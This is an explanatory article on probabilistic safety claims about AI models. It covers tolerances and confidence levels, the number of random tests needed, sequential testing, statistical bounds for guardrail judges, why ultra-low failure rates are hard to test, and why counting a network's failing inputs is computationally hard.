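# Probabilistic safety claims about AI models: replacing "every input" with "almost every input"

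## What changes when a safety claim allows rare exceptions

A safety claim about an AI model is a statement that the model does not behave in some unwanted way, such as an image classifier mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign or a chatbot giving instructions for making a nerve agent. The simplest kind covers every input in a stated set, so one counterexample refutes it. Engineers can sometimes prove such a claim for a small program or neural network. They mostly cannot for the large networks behind current AI products, because nobody can try all the inputs, and the known proof techniques become too slow or too imprecise at that size. Since the late 2010s, many researchers have worked with a weaker kind of claim that allows rare failures and that a tester can often check.

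Another reason to want the weaker claim is that the one without exceptions is usually false. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. They argue that training the network to make no mistakes is almost certainly infeasible, but the manufacturer still needs to know how often it goes wrong to decide whether to put it on the road. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for stating and testing such claims, similarly regards some local failures in language models as inevitable because there are so many possible prompts.

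### The two claims

A universal claim has this form:

> For every input x in the set X, the model is safe on x.

A probabilistic claim has this form:

The model fails with probability at most ε on an input x drawn at random from the distribution D. A check establishes this bound with confidence 1−δ.

A model's failure set is the set of inputs on which it fails. This set is empty under the universal claim, but under the probabilistic claim it may contain billions of inputs, provided that a random draw from D is rarely one of them.

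Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers customers' questions about medicines. The pharmacy wants the bot never to recommend more than the maximum safe dose, and a script can check any reply against a table of doses.

D is the source of the questions. The obvious choice is the stream of questions that customers really send, which a tester can approximate with a random sample from last month's logs. The measured failure probability then applies only to that stream. Suppose the bot sometimes reads pounds as kilograms, and so recommends too large a dose in 1% of the questions that give a patient's weight in pounds, but never in other questions. In Germany, where perhaps one question in 10,000 gives a weight in pounds, its failure probability is one in a million. If the pharmacy then opens in the United States, where, say, one question in five does, the same bot will fail on one question in 500 there.

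*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses separate symbols for the distribution of test queries and the distribution of queries after release, although its forecasts assume that the two match. A test can also use a narrow D deliberately. Chaudhary and colleagues tested the vision-language model Qwen-VL only on right turns in rainy weather, and found that it gave incorrect or unsafe driving responses with probability at least 90%. An average over all driving could easily have hidden this failure rate.

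The tolerance ε is the largest failure probability that the claim allows. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019), which defines robustness this way for settings without an attacker, calls it a "tunable knob". The right setting depends on how much harm a failure would do. The essay *Low stakes alignment* argues that average performance is enough when no single action matters much and people can retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. A film recommender meets those conditions, but a bot that recommends drug doses does not, so a pharmacy using one would want a very small ε. The pharmacy would also want to define "failure" carefully, because a slightly high dose and a fatal one count equally toward the failure probability.

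At ε = 0, the two claims are nearly equivalent. Webb and colleagues equate a failure probability of exactly zero with the classical, formally verified case, which is right as long as D gives some weight to every input in X. If D never produces a particular input, the model can fail on that input while the failure probability stays at zero.

δ concerns the check. A tester who runs the bot on random questions can be lucky: a bot that fails on one question in a thousand still has about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand random tests without an error. δ is a ceiling on that kind of luck. With δ = 5%, the procedure wrongly accepts a bot whose failure probability exceeds ε at most one time in twenty. People often read "95% confidence" as a 95% chance that this particular bot is within tolerance, but it describes how reliable the procedure is, whichever bot the tester applies it to.

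Statisticians call such guarantees "probably approximately correct", where ε corresponds to "approximately" and δ to "probably". Some methods need no δ. For example, *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that adds up the probabilities of a language model's possible replies, so its bounds do not depend on a random sample being representative.

### One bad input in a trillion

A model can violate the universal claim and still satisfy the probabilistic one, even with a very small tolerance. A model that takes 40-bit inputs, the length of five eight-bit characters, has 2^40 possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. If it fails on exactly one of them, the universal claim is false. But if D gives every input equal probability, the failure probability is 2^-40, about 10^-12, so the probabilistic claim holds for any tolerance a tester is likely to set. A tester who tries a million random inputs has less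 than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the failure.

A tester could still settle the universal claim for 40-bit inputs by trying them all. A machine that runs the model a million times a second would finish in about thirteen days. For ten-character (80-bit) inputs, the same machine would need about 38 billion years, and most questions to a chatbot are longer than that.

The figure of 10^-12 also depends heavily on the assumption that all strings are equally likely. If the one bad string is "hello", real users will enter it on the first day.

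### Three places where the randomness can sit

In the pharmacy example, which question arrives is random. This type of claim is about a population of inputs. Here, it means that at most a fraction ε of the questions customers send across the deployment lead to an overdose. Operators and regulators usually want to know this, but it gives no assurance to a customer whose question is in the failure set.

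Much of the research on image classifiers instead fixes one input and disturbs it with random noise. Webb and colleagues, for example, take an image of a handwritten digit, sample at random from all images within a given distance of it (a perturbation ball), and measure how often the predicted digit changes. The corresponding universal claim is that no image in the ball changes the prediction. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) presents the two definitions side by side as "probabilistic" and "adversarial" robustness, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still builds on the definition by Webb and colleagues. Randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it, uses the same kind of noise.

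For the pharmacy, the equivalent test would add random typing errors to one question about paracetamol. A good result is evidence that typing errors rarely spoil the answer to that question. It doesn't show whether the bot handles ibuprofen, and a tester who wants to know about customers in general has to repeat the test over many questions from D.

Language models add another source of chance because their output is random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The same question about a drug can therefore get a correct dose one time and an overdose the next. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed prompt produces the unwanted behavior. If it is at most ε, then at most a fraction ε of the replies the model would give to that prompt are bad. Nazeri, Schmuck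 and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute bounds on this probability and remark that it is rarely exactly zero. The last step of the model's computation gives every token a positive probability, so unless the operator cuts off the unlikely tokens, every possible reply has some chance of appearing, including the harmful ones. A claim that the model never produces a certain reply is then false whatever the prompt.

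*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the inputs and the sampled outputs as two separate axes of safety. The overall failure probability p is the elicitation probability averaged over prompts drawn from D, so very different models can have the same p. Suppose that bot A gives an overdose every time someone asks one particular question, which makes up a millionth of the traffic, and is otherwise perfect. Bot B has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an overdose on every question. Both have p = 10^-6 and produce overdoses equally often on ordinary traffic. But someone who wants an overdose and knows bot A's question needs only one attempt with bot A, while with bot B they would have to ask about 690,000 times for an even chance of success.

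### How rare failures add up in use

A failure probability describes one use, and a popular model gets a great many. If each use fails with probability p, then N uses bring Np failures on average. If the uses are also independent of each other, all N go well with probability (1−p)^N, so the probability of at least one failure is 1−(1−p)^N. For p = 10^-6 this gives:

| Number of uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
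|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Angell and colleagues use the example in the third row, a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance of failure on each, and round the chance of at least one failure a day to 1. This approximates 1−(1−p)^N as Np, which works well only when Np is far below 1. At Np = 1, the chance of a day without any failure is still 37%.

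When prompts have different elicitation probabilities, the chance of at least one failure is 1−(1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ), for one sampled reply to each of n queries. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. The formula assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster, for example because a faulty software update affects everyone on the same afternoon, the average number of failures stays at Np, but more days have none and a few days have very many.

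A pharmacy chain that handles 20,000 questions a day with p = 10^-6 can expect one overdose recommendation every 50 days. A general chatbot handles far more messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,627 million messages a day on the consumer versions of ChatGPT in late June 2025. If one message in a million led to a failure, there would be about 2,600 failures a day. To keep the average below one a day, p would have to be under about 4 × 10^-10. Today's requirement is probably stricter, because the service had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025, and a year later OpenAI put its active users at more than a billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Jones and colleagues point out that safety evaluations typically contain only hundreds to thousands of queries.

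By this measure the 40-bit model does very well. At 2,627 million random inputs a day, it would fail about once in fourteen months.

### Inputs that somebody chooses

All of this arithmetic assumes that the inputs come from D, but an attacker has no reason to draw them from D. Computer security has long dealt with this problem. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrast it with ordinary engineering, which programs "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong by accident. The designer of a cryptographic protocol has to assume that an opponent controls the network and makes it give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

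One of their cases is a large British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine wrote another customer's account number onto his own card, typed in his own PIN and withdrew the other customer's money. Ordinary wear on a magnetic strip would practically never produce another customer's valid account number, so the probability of this failure was close to zero under any realistic distribution of accidents. But the thief could cause it whenever he liked, and he taught others how.

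If the failure probability under D is at most ε, and a change in use makes no input more than K times as common as it was under D, then the new failure probability is at most Kε. The pharmacy's move from Germany to the United States made questions with pounds 2,000 times as common, and its failure probability rose by the same factor. For ordinary changes in the customer base, a tester may be able to guess K and choose ε small enough to leave a margin. But an attacker who knows the 40-bit model's bad string sends it every time, so K is 2^40 and the failure probability goes from 10^-12 to 1.

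Filling D with hostile prompts helps only in part. Chaudhary and colleagues used adversarial prompts to test whether Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, gives away private email information, and found with 95% confidence that it does so at least 24% of the time under those prompts. But a fixed collection of attacks is still a distribution, so the result covers only attackers who draw from it. Jones and colleagues likewise limit their misuse forecasts to non-adaptive adversaries. An adaptive adversary chooses each input after studying the model or its answers, and may arrive at prompts outside D. The universal claim would still cover those prompts if they are within X.

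Whether allowing rare exceptions is a good trade depends on how much a tester can establish about a model too large to verify by proof, and on how much protection remains once someone searches for the exceptions.

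## Evidence from random tests

The most direct way to support a probabilistic claim is to draw inputs from D, run the model on them and count the failures. The tester doesn't need access to the model's weights or a theory of how the model works. Most of the mathematics is older than neural networks and applies to them unchanged.

### A run without failures

Suppose the pharmacy's bot answers n random questions and gets no dose wrong. If its failure probability were above ε, it would pass each test with probability below 1−ε, and it would pass n independent tests in a row with probability below (1−ε)^n. The tester wants the chance of this kind of luck to be at most δ, so n has to satisfy

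(1−ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1−ε). For small ε, −ln(1−ε) is almost exactly ε, so

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3, so about 3/ε tests without a failure support a tolerance of ε.

| Tolerance ε | Failure-free tests needed (95% confidence) | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 10^-6 | about 3.0 million | 35 days |
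| 10^-9 | about 3.0 billion | 95 years |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the number of tests only from 3/ε to 6.9/ε, but dividing the tolerance ε by ten requires ten times as many tests.

The formula doesn't include the size of the model or the number of possible inputs. Each test is like a toss of a biased coin, and the tester only wants to know its bias. So 2,995 passes support the same claim about a model with 40-bit inputs as about a chatbot with a trillion parameters, although a larger model costs more to run.

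### When some tests fail

If the bot fails k of its n tests, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is δ/2, and its lower end is the one at which the chance of seeing k or more is δ/2. Three wrong doses in 10,000 questions give a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 10,000.

A tester who cares only about the upper limit can assign all of δ to it. With k = 0 the calculation then reduces to (1−ε)^n = δ, the rule for a run without failures. To support a tolerance of one in a thousand at 95% confidence, the tester needs 2,995 tests if none fails, about 4,700 if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

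Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and more general. It covers any score between 0 and 1, such as a rating of how harmful a reply is. To estimate the average score to within ±t with confidence 1−δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

With Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 tests. Estimating it to within one in a million takes about 1.8 trillion, whereas showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. The number of tests grows with the inverse square of the margin of error because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a failure rate near 50%, where results vary most. This makes the inequality imprecise for rare failures. After 1,000 tests without a failure, its one-sided version puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3.9%, while the zero-failure rule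 puts it at 0.3%.

All these formulas assume that the tester fixed n in advance. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and decides to continue to 4,742, the number required when one failure is allowed. This gives the bot two chances to pass, so if its true failure probability is one in a thousand, it passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

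Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the tester look at the results after every test. Computer scientists use it in statistical model checking, which runs a system on random inputs and tests a hypothesis about how often it behaves correctly. Pham, Li and Sun (2020) built it into SOCRATES, a platform for analysing neural networks.

The tester first chooses two failure probabilities with a small gap between them, the indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable. In one example, Pham and colleagues' settings amount to 4.5% and 5.5%. The tester also chooses two error rates: α, the chance of rejecting a model that fails at most 4.5% of the time, and β, the chance of accepting one that fails at least 5.5% of the time. Both are 5% here. The test then goes as follows:

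1. Set a ratio to 1.
2. Draw a random input and run the model on it.
3. After a pass, multiply the ratio by 0.945/0.955, or about 0.99. After a failure, multiply it by 0.055/0.045, or about 1.22. Each factor compares how probable the result is at a failure rate of 5.5% and at 4.5%.
4. Accept the model if the ratio has fallen to β/(1−α), about 0.053. Reject it if the ratio has reached (1−β)/α, which is 19. Otherwise return to step 2.

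Pham and colleagues applied this to a small network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They tested the property that one particular advisory should never get the top score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The test accepted the network after 300 samples. With these settings, the test ends after 280 samples if all of them pass, and each failure adds about 20, so 300 samples corresponds to 299 passes and one failure.

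The zero-failure rule could have excluded a failure rate of 5.5% after only 53 passes. But a tester who follows that rule rejects a model at its first failure, and so would reject a model with an acceptable 4.5% failure rate about nine times in ten. The sequential test uses the extra samples to avoid this. Pham and colleagues describe the accepted hypothesis as a success rate of at least 95.5%, but the test's guarantee is slightly weaker, because β only limits the probability of accepting a model that succeeds at most 94.5% of the time. A model with a success rate between these two values may be accepted or rejected.

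An optimizer that searches for inputs violating the property then found one in under a second. The main experiment showed the same pattern across 2,494 combinations of a network and a property. The search found counterexamples in about 1,000 of them, while the sequential test, at its strictest setting (a 99% success rate), rejected only 214. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, the test accepted all 99 tasks, although the search had found a misclassified image within the permitted distance in 89 of them. These results are compatible because the images within that distance can include counterexamples that random sampling almost never hits.

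Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, give an idea of how many samples such tests need. They trained neural networks and other classifiers to predict whether a physical system, such as a quadcopter, would reach an unsafe state. They tested whether accuracy was above 99.5% or 99.8%, and whether the rates of missed dangers and false alarms were below 0.5% or 0.2%. With both of the test's error rates set at 1% and an indifference region 0.2 percentage points wide, only 10 of 126 tests needed more than 10,000 samples, and 11 finished in under 1,000. At these settings, accepting a classifier takes nearly 2,300 samples even if it makes no errors, so those 11 tests must have been rejections, which take fewer samples when a classifier is clearly bad.

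### Fitting a simpler function to the samples

A count of passes doesn't show how close the model came to failing. PAC ("probably approximately correct") style verification tries to recover some of that information by fitting a simple function, called a surrogate, to the sampled results. DeepPAC is a tool that does this for neural networks.

Suppose a tester samples random images from a perturbation ball around an image of a 7 and runs a digit classifier on them. For each image, the tester records the classifier's lead, which is its score for 7 minus its highest score for any other digit. A negative lead is a failure. The tester then fits a linear function of the pixels to these leads and finds the smallest margin m such that every sampled lead is within m of the function. The minimum of the linear function over the ball is easy to find, even though finding the classifier's smallest lead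 there may be infeasible. If that minimum is greater than m, the classifier can fail only on images where its lead differs from the linear function by more than m.

The scenario approach, a method from optimization theory, bounds how often such departures happen. If the fitting is a convex optimization problem with d adjustable numbers, then

n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

samples are enough to show, with confidence 1−δ, that a new random image departs by more than m with probability at most ε. Here the size of the input does matter. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so the linear function and its margin have 786 adjustable numbers, and a tolerance of 1% at 95% confidence takes about 158,000 samples. A tester can avoid most of this by fitting the function on one batch of images, freezing it, and using a second batch only to set the margin. Only one number is then adjustable, the condition becomes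 (1−ε)^n ≤ δ again, and 299 images in the second batch are enough.

Using a surrogate does not give a better bound on failure probability than plain testing. If the surrogate stays above its margin everywhere in the ball, then every image used to set that margin passed, and the zero-failure rule already supports the same ε. The surrogate is useful for finding counterexamples, because it shows where in the ball the classifier's lead is smallest.

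### Bounds for models that judge other models

Developers now often use one language model to check the replies of another. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) compute upper limits on how often such a judge is wrong. They fine-tuned five guardrail models, which label a prompt and its reply as safe or unsafe, on four benchmarks. They derived each limit from the same examples they used for training.

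Ordinarily a tester can't reuse training examples, because a model may have memorised them. Reuse becomes possible if the bound accounts for how the judge was chosen. If a tester picks the best of M candidate judges after seeing all their results, allotting δ/M to each candidate keeps the total chance of a wrong bound at δ. This turns ln(1/δ) into ln(1/δ) + ln M. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to unequal shares of δ, fixed before anyone sees the data. Lamb and colleagues give larger shares to judges with shorter descriptions. A judge that takes b bits to write down gets a share of roughly 2^-b, which adds about 0.69b to the logarithm. An 80-bit description adds 55, and a million-bit description adds about 690,000.

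They therefore froze the guardrail model and trained only a tiny add-on. In its most compressed form, the add-on takes about 80 bits for a judge with 8 billion parameters, the same space as ten characters of text. The usual add-ons, called LoRA, took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, the largest benchmark. With these add-ons, the upper limit on the error rate was 100% in every case.

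The table shows the results for the compressed add-ons across the five models, at 95% confidence.

| Benchmark | Examples | Error rate on separate test data | Upper limit from PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

On BeaverTails, the limits are very close to the measured error rates, but those rates are high. The compressed judges' error rates there were also 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges, for which the method gives no useful limit.

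Lamb and colleagues found that a plain held-out test gave tighter limits than PAC-Bayes once they set aside about 10% of the data on the two small benchmarks, or 1% on Aegis. On Egida, 10% is only 79 examples, but with a measured error of 17%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 31%, which is below every PAC-Bayes limit in that row. PAC-Bayes is mainly useful to developers who can't spare even that much labelled data.

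The limits hold only while the model being judged, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same. The frozen guardrail model must also be independent of the benchmark examples. If its original developers had trained it on those examples, the short description of the add-on would no longer account for everything the judge had learned from them.

Conformal methods use a separate calibration sample, so their bounds need no penalty for complexity. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) apply one to a language model's replies. A guardrail model gives each reply a risk score between 0 and 1. They average the scores over the calibration prompts, compute one upper limit on the risk from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality and another from the binomial distribution, and take the smaller. They also use the method in reverse, choosing a risk level and selecting settings that should keep the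 risk below it. When they set that level at 0.10, the risk stayed below it for every setting they evaluated on two sets of harmful requests with added text optimized to break the model's safeguards.

But "risk" here means risk as rated by a guardrail model. The system also uses a guardrail model during generation to discard and rewrite passages that score badly. If the same guardrail model does both jobs, a harmful reply that it misclassifies as safe passes the filter and also counts as safe in the bound.

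### How the tests can mislead

A judge that is wrong 16% of the time is of little use for checking a tolerance of one in a million. The judge either flags a failure or is wrong about it, so the failure probability is at most the rate of flagged replies plus the judge's error rate. With a 16% error rate, even a run with no flags only shows that failures are below about 16%. Knowing which errors the judge makes can help. If it misses a random half of all failures, the tester can double the bound on the rate of flagged replies. But no number of tests will reveal a type of failure that the judge always misses, such as an overdose written in words instead of digits.

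Repetition also makes a test set look larger than it is. Suppose the pharmacy writes 3,000 question templates and generates 1,000 variants of each. If all the variants of a template pass or fail together, the three million tests count as only 3,000, and they support a tolerance of 10^-3 rather than 10^-6. This problem is severe for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, because each step depends on the ones before. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating bounds from such dependent records as an open problem. A tester can count each complete task as one test, but then even a thousand-step task counts only once.

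The test inputs also have to come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use, as the pharmacy's move from Germany to the United States showed. In the ACAS Xu example, Pham and colleagues sampled each input uniformly from its permitted range, but there is no reason to expect real aircraft encounters to be distributed that way.

The most common mistake is probably to retune the model on its own test. If the pharmacy finds a wrong dose, patches the bot and runs the same questions again, a perfect score is almost no evidence of how the bot will do on new questions. Using new questions for each version is better but still not enough. If a team tries 20 versions, each failing slightly more than once in a thousand questions, and tests each on a new set of 2,995, there is about a 64% chance that at least one version passes. Dividing δ by 20 solves this and only doubles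 the number of tests per version, but the team has to keep count of its attempts.

A fix can also break something else. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no upper limit on how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures afterwards. This applies fairly strongly to neural networks, because retraining one to correct a single answer can change many others.

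### Failure rates too small to test

Aviation engineers recognized decades ago that even very low failure rates can add up to a substantial risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour for critical systems in civil aircraft. At this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

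Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli remark that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is this low would take about three times the average time to failure, with no failures during the test.

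Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the bugs already found and fixed. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing finds the frequent bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of operation.

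The argument depends on how often inputs arrive and how quickly they can be tested, as well as on ε. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail in a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing for the same requirement would take 16 days. They exclude such systems from their subject, but a chatbot is closer to them than a flight controller is. Its developer can run many copies at once, and in mid-2025 ChatGPT's users were sending three billion messages, the number needed for ε = 10^-9, about every 27 hours.

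Checking the answers is the harder part, and Butler and Finelli say it often takes much longer than running the program. At one minute per reply, human reviewers would need about 25,000 working years to check three billion replies. An automatic checker is fast enough, but its own error rate has to be below 10^-9. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long test runs of conventional software feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers could be trusted.

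The usual reply to the infeasibility argument is that engineers don't rely on tests alone. They also know how a system was designed, what they have proved about its parts and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 1993 that combining such evidence supports stronger claims, but concluded that the gain was too small for the strictest requirements. They still held this view in 2011, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. They also put more emphasis on the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no faults.

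A short calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose engineers judge that a program has a 90% chance of being perfect. After n tests without a failure, Bayes' rule puts the probability that its failure rate still exceeds ε at no more than

0.1(1−ε)^n / (0.9 + 0.1(1−ε)^n).

This drops to 5% after about 0.75/ε tests, a quarter of the 3/ε that a tester needs without the prior judgment. For ε = 10^-9, that is still about 750 million tests. The result also depends on where the 90% came from. Littlewood and Strigini complain that hardly anyone collects data such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

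For a large neural network the probability of perfection is close to zero, so this approach is of little use for the network itself, but it may still work for a simple program that checks the network's output. Littlewood and Strigini mention such "asymmetric" systems as a good use for this kind of evidence. Suppose the pharmacy's script checks every reply against the dose table before a customer sees it. If the bot recommends an overdose at most once in 10,000 replies, and there is a 1% chance that the script has any fault at all, then the chance that a random reply is an overdose that gets through is at most one in a million. The pharmacy could support the figure for the bot with 30,000 tests, whereas testing the bot and script together would take three million. The multiplication is valid only if the reasons for doubting the bot and the script are unrelated. A wrong entry in the dose table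 could violate that condition. If the bot had learned its doses from the same table, it would recommend the overdose and the script would approve it.

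## The difficulty of computing the fraction of failing inputs

A developer who has the model's weights could try to calculate the failure probability directly instead of running random tests. This would remove the need for δ and might avoid the billions of tests that a tiny ε requires. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, explains why this calculation is hard.

In the simplest setting, an input is a string of n bits and D gives every string equal probability. The failure probability is then the fraction of the 2^n inputs on which the model fails. Suppose the model is a ReLU network. Each of its units, or neurons, computes a weighted sum and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. Four tasks that sound alike differ greatly in difficulty:

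| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether any input fails | NP-complete |
| Count the failing inputs exactly | #P-complete |
| Estimate the fraction to within ±ε | Easy by random sampling, unless ε is tiny |
| Estimate the fraction to within a constant factor | NP-hard, but feasible with an NP oracle |

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check fast, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does any input fail?" is in NP because a failing input is a proof, and a computer can check it by running the network on it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also in NP.

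*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a tool for proving properties of ReLU networks, includes a proof that deciding whether such a network has any failing input is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in this proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). One gap concerns inputs that are real numbers. An earlier version of their work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), points out that such an input can serve as a proof only if there is a limit on how much space it takes to write down. Using a list of the neurons that pass on a positive value as the proof avoids this problem. Once the list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a failing input quickly. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

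#P is the class of problems that ask how many such proofs exist. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that counting a network's failing inputs is #P-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. An exact count also settles whether any input fails, so counting can't be easier than deciding.

### A network that hides a formula

Both hardness results use a construction that turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, such as

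(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the formula is true if every clause is true. Deciding whether any choice of true and false makes such a formula true is a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. The network works as follows:

1. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Wherever a clause contains "not a", compute 1 − a.
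3. For each clause, add its three values to get s, then compute 1 − max(0, 1 − s). This gives 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is.
4. Add up the results for all the clauses. The network "fails" if the total equals the number of clauses.

With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, the first clause has s = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 and gives 1. The second clause has s = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 and also gives 1, so the total is 2 and the network fails on this input. With all three variables at 0, the first clause gives 0, the total is 1 and the network passes.

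The failing inputs are exactly the ones that make the formula true. In this example, the first clause rules out the input 000 and the second rules out 110, so the network fails on the other six inputs. Three variables allow eight clauses of this kind, and each rules out a different input. A network built from seven of them fails on one input in eight, and a network built from all eight never fails.

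With n variables, the fraction of failing inputs is either 0 or at least 2^-n. For 300 variables, the smallest fraction above zero is about 5 × 10^-91. Anyone who could always tell a fraction this small from zero in a reasonable time could also solve 3-SAT in a reasonable time.

### Why a tolerance makes the problem easier

Random testing can't distinguish a 300-variable network with one failing input from a network with none. A tester with a tolerance of 10^-6 doesn't need to distinguish them, because both are within the tolerance. The tester only has to reject networks that fail on more than one in a million inputs and accept networks that never fail. The tester may accept or reject a network that fails on some inputs, but no more than one in a million.

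The relaxation helps only because ε is well above 2^-n. If ε is below 2^-n, even one failing input is too many, so the probabilistic claim becomes the universal claim. The zero-failure rule then requires more than about 3 × 2^n tests, three times the number of inputs. For the model with 40-bit inputs, this means 3.3 trillion random tests, while trying every input once would take 1.1 trillion.

Estimating the fraction within a constant factor is also hard. A method whose answer was always between half and double the true fraction would have to return 0 for a network that never fails and a positive number for a network with one failing input, so it would solve 3-SAT. The same argument holds for a factor of a million. Yet constant-factor accuracy is the natural goal when failures are rare. An engineer can use an estimate of 10^-9 that is accurate within a factor of two, but learns little from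 an estimate of 0 ± 0.01.

Even a large tolerance is hard to check if the verdict must be exact. Suppose someone had a fast method for deciding whether more than half of a network's inputs fail. To count the k failures of a network with n input bits, they could add one more bit. When the new bit is 0, the enlarged network behaves like the original, and when it is 1, the network fails on exactly j inputs, for a j of their choice. More than half of all inputs then fail exactly when k + j is greater than 2^n. By varying j to halve the range of possible values of k each time, they would find k after using the method about n times. Wald's sequential test avoids this difficulty because it allows either verdict when the failing fraction lies in an indifference region around the tolerance.

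An estimate within a constant factor becomes feasible with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in one step. Larry Stockmeyer proved this in the 1980s. One method based on the same idea works by repeated halving. Each round picks a random subset of the input bits and keeps only the inputs in which an even number of those bits are 1, which usually leaves about half of the failing inputs. The oracle then checks whether any failing inputs remain, and the rounds continue until none do. If this takes s rounds, there were probably around 2^s failing inputs. Running the method on several copies of the network at once makes the estimate more precise. If the network fails on k inputs, ten copies all fail on k^10 combinations of inputs, so an error of a factor of 1,000 in that count becomes an error of a factor of about two in k.

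No such oracle exists, but programs that search for failing inputs can partly stand in for it. They may take exponential time in the worst case but are often much faster.

### What a tester can hand to a checker

A single failing input refutes the claim that a model never fails. Anyone with the model and that input can confirm the failure in one run, however long the input took to find. Supporting the claim is harder. Most complexity theorists believe that some networks never fail but have no short proof of that fact.

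Refuting a probabilistic claim usually takes far more than one failing input. For the 40-bit model with equally likely inputs and a tolerance of 10^-6, a critic would need to list about 1.1 million failing inputs. The critic could instead offer statistical evidence, such as a set of random tests with too many failures.

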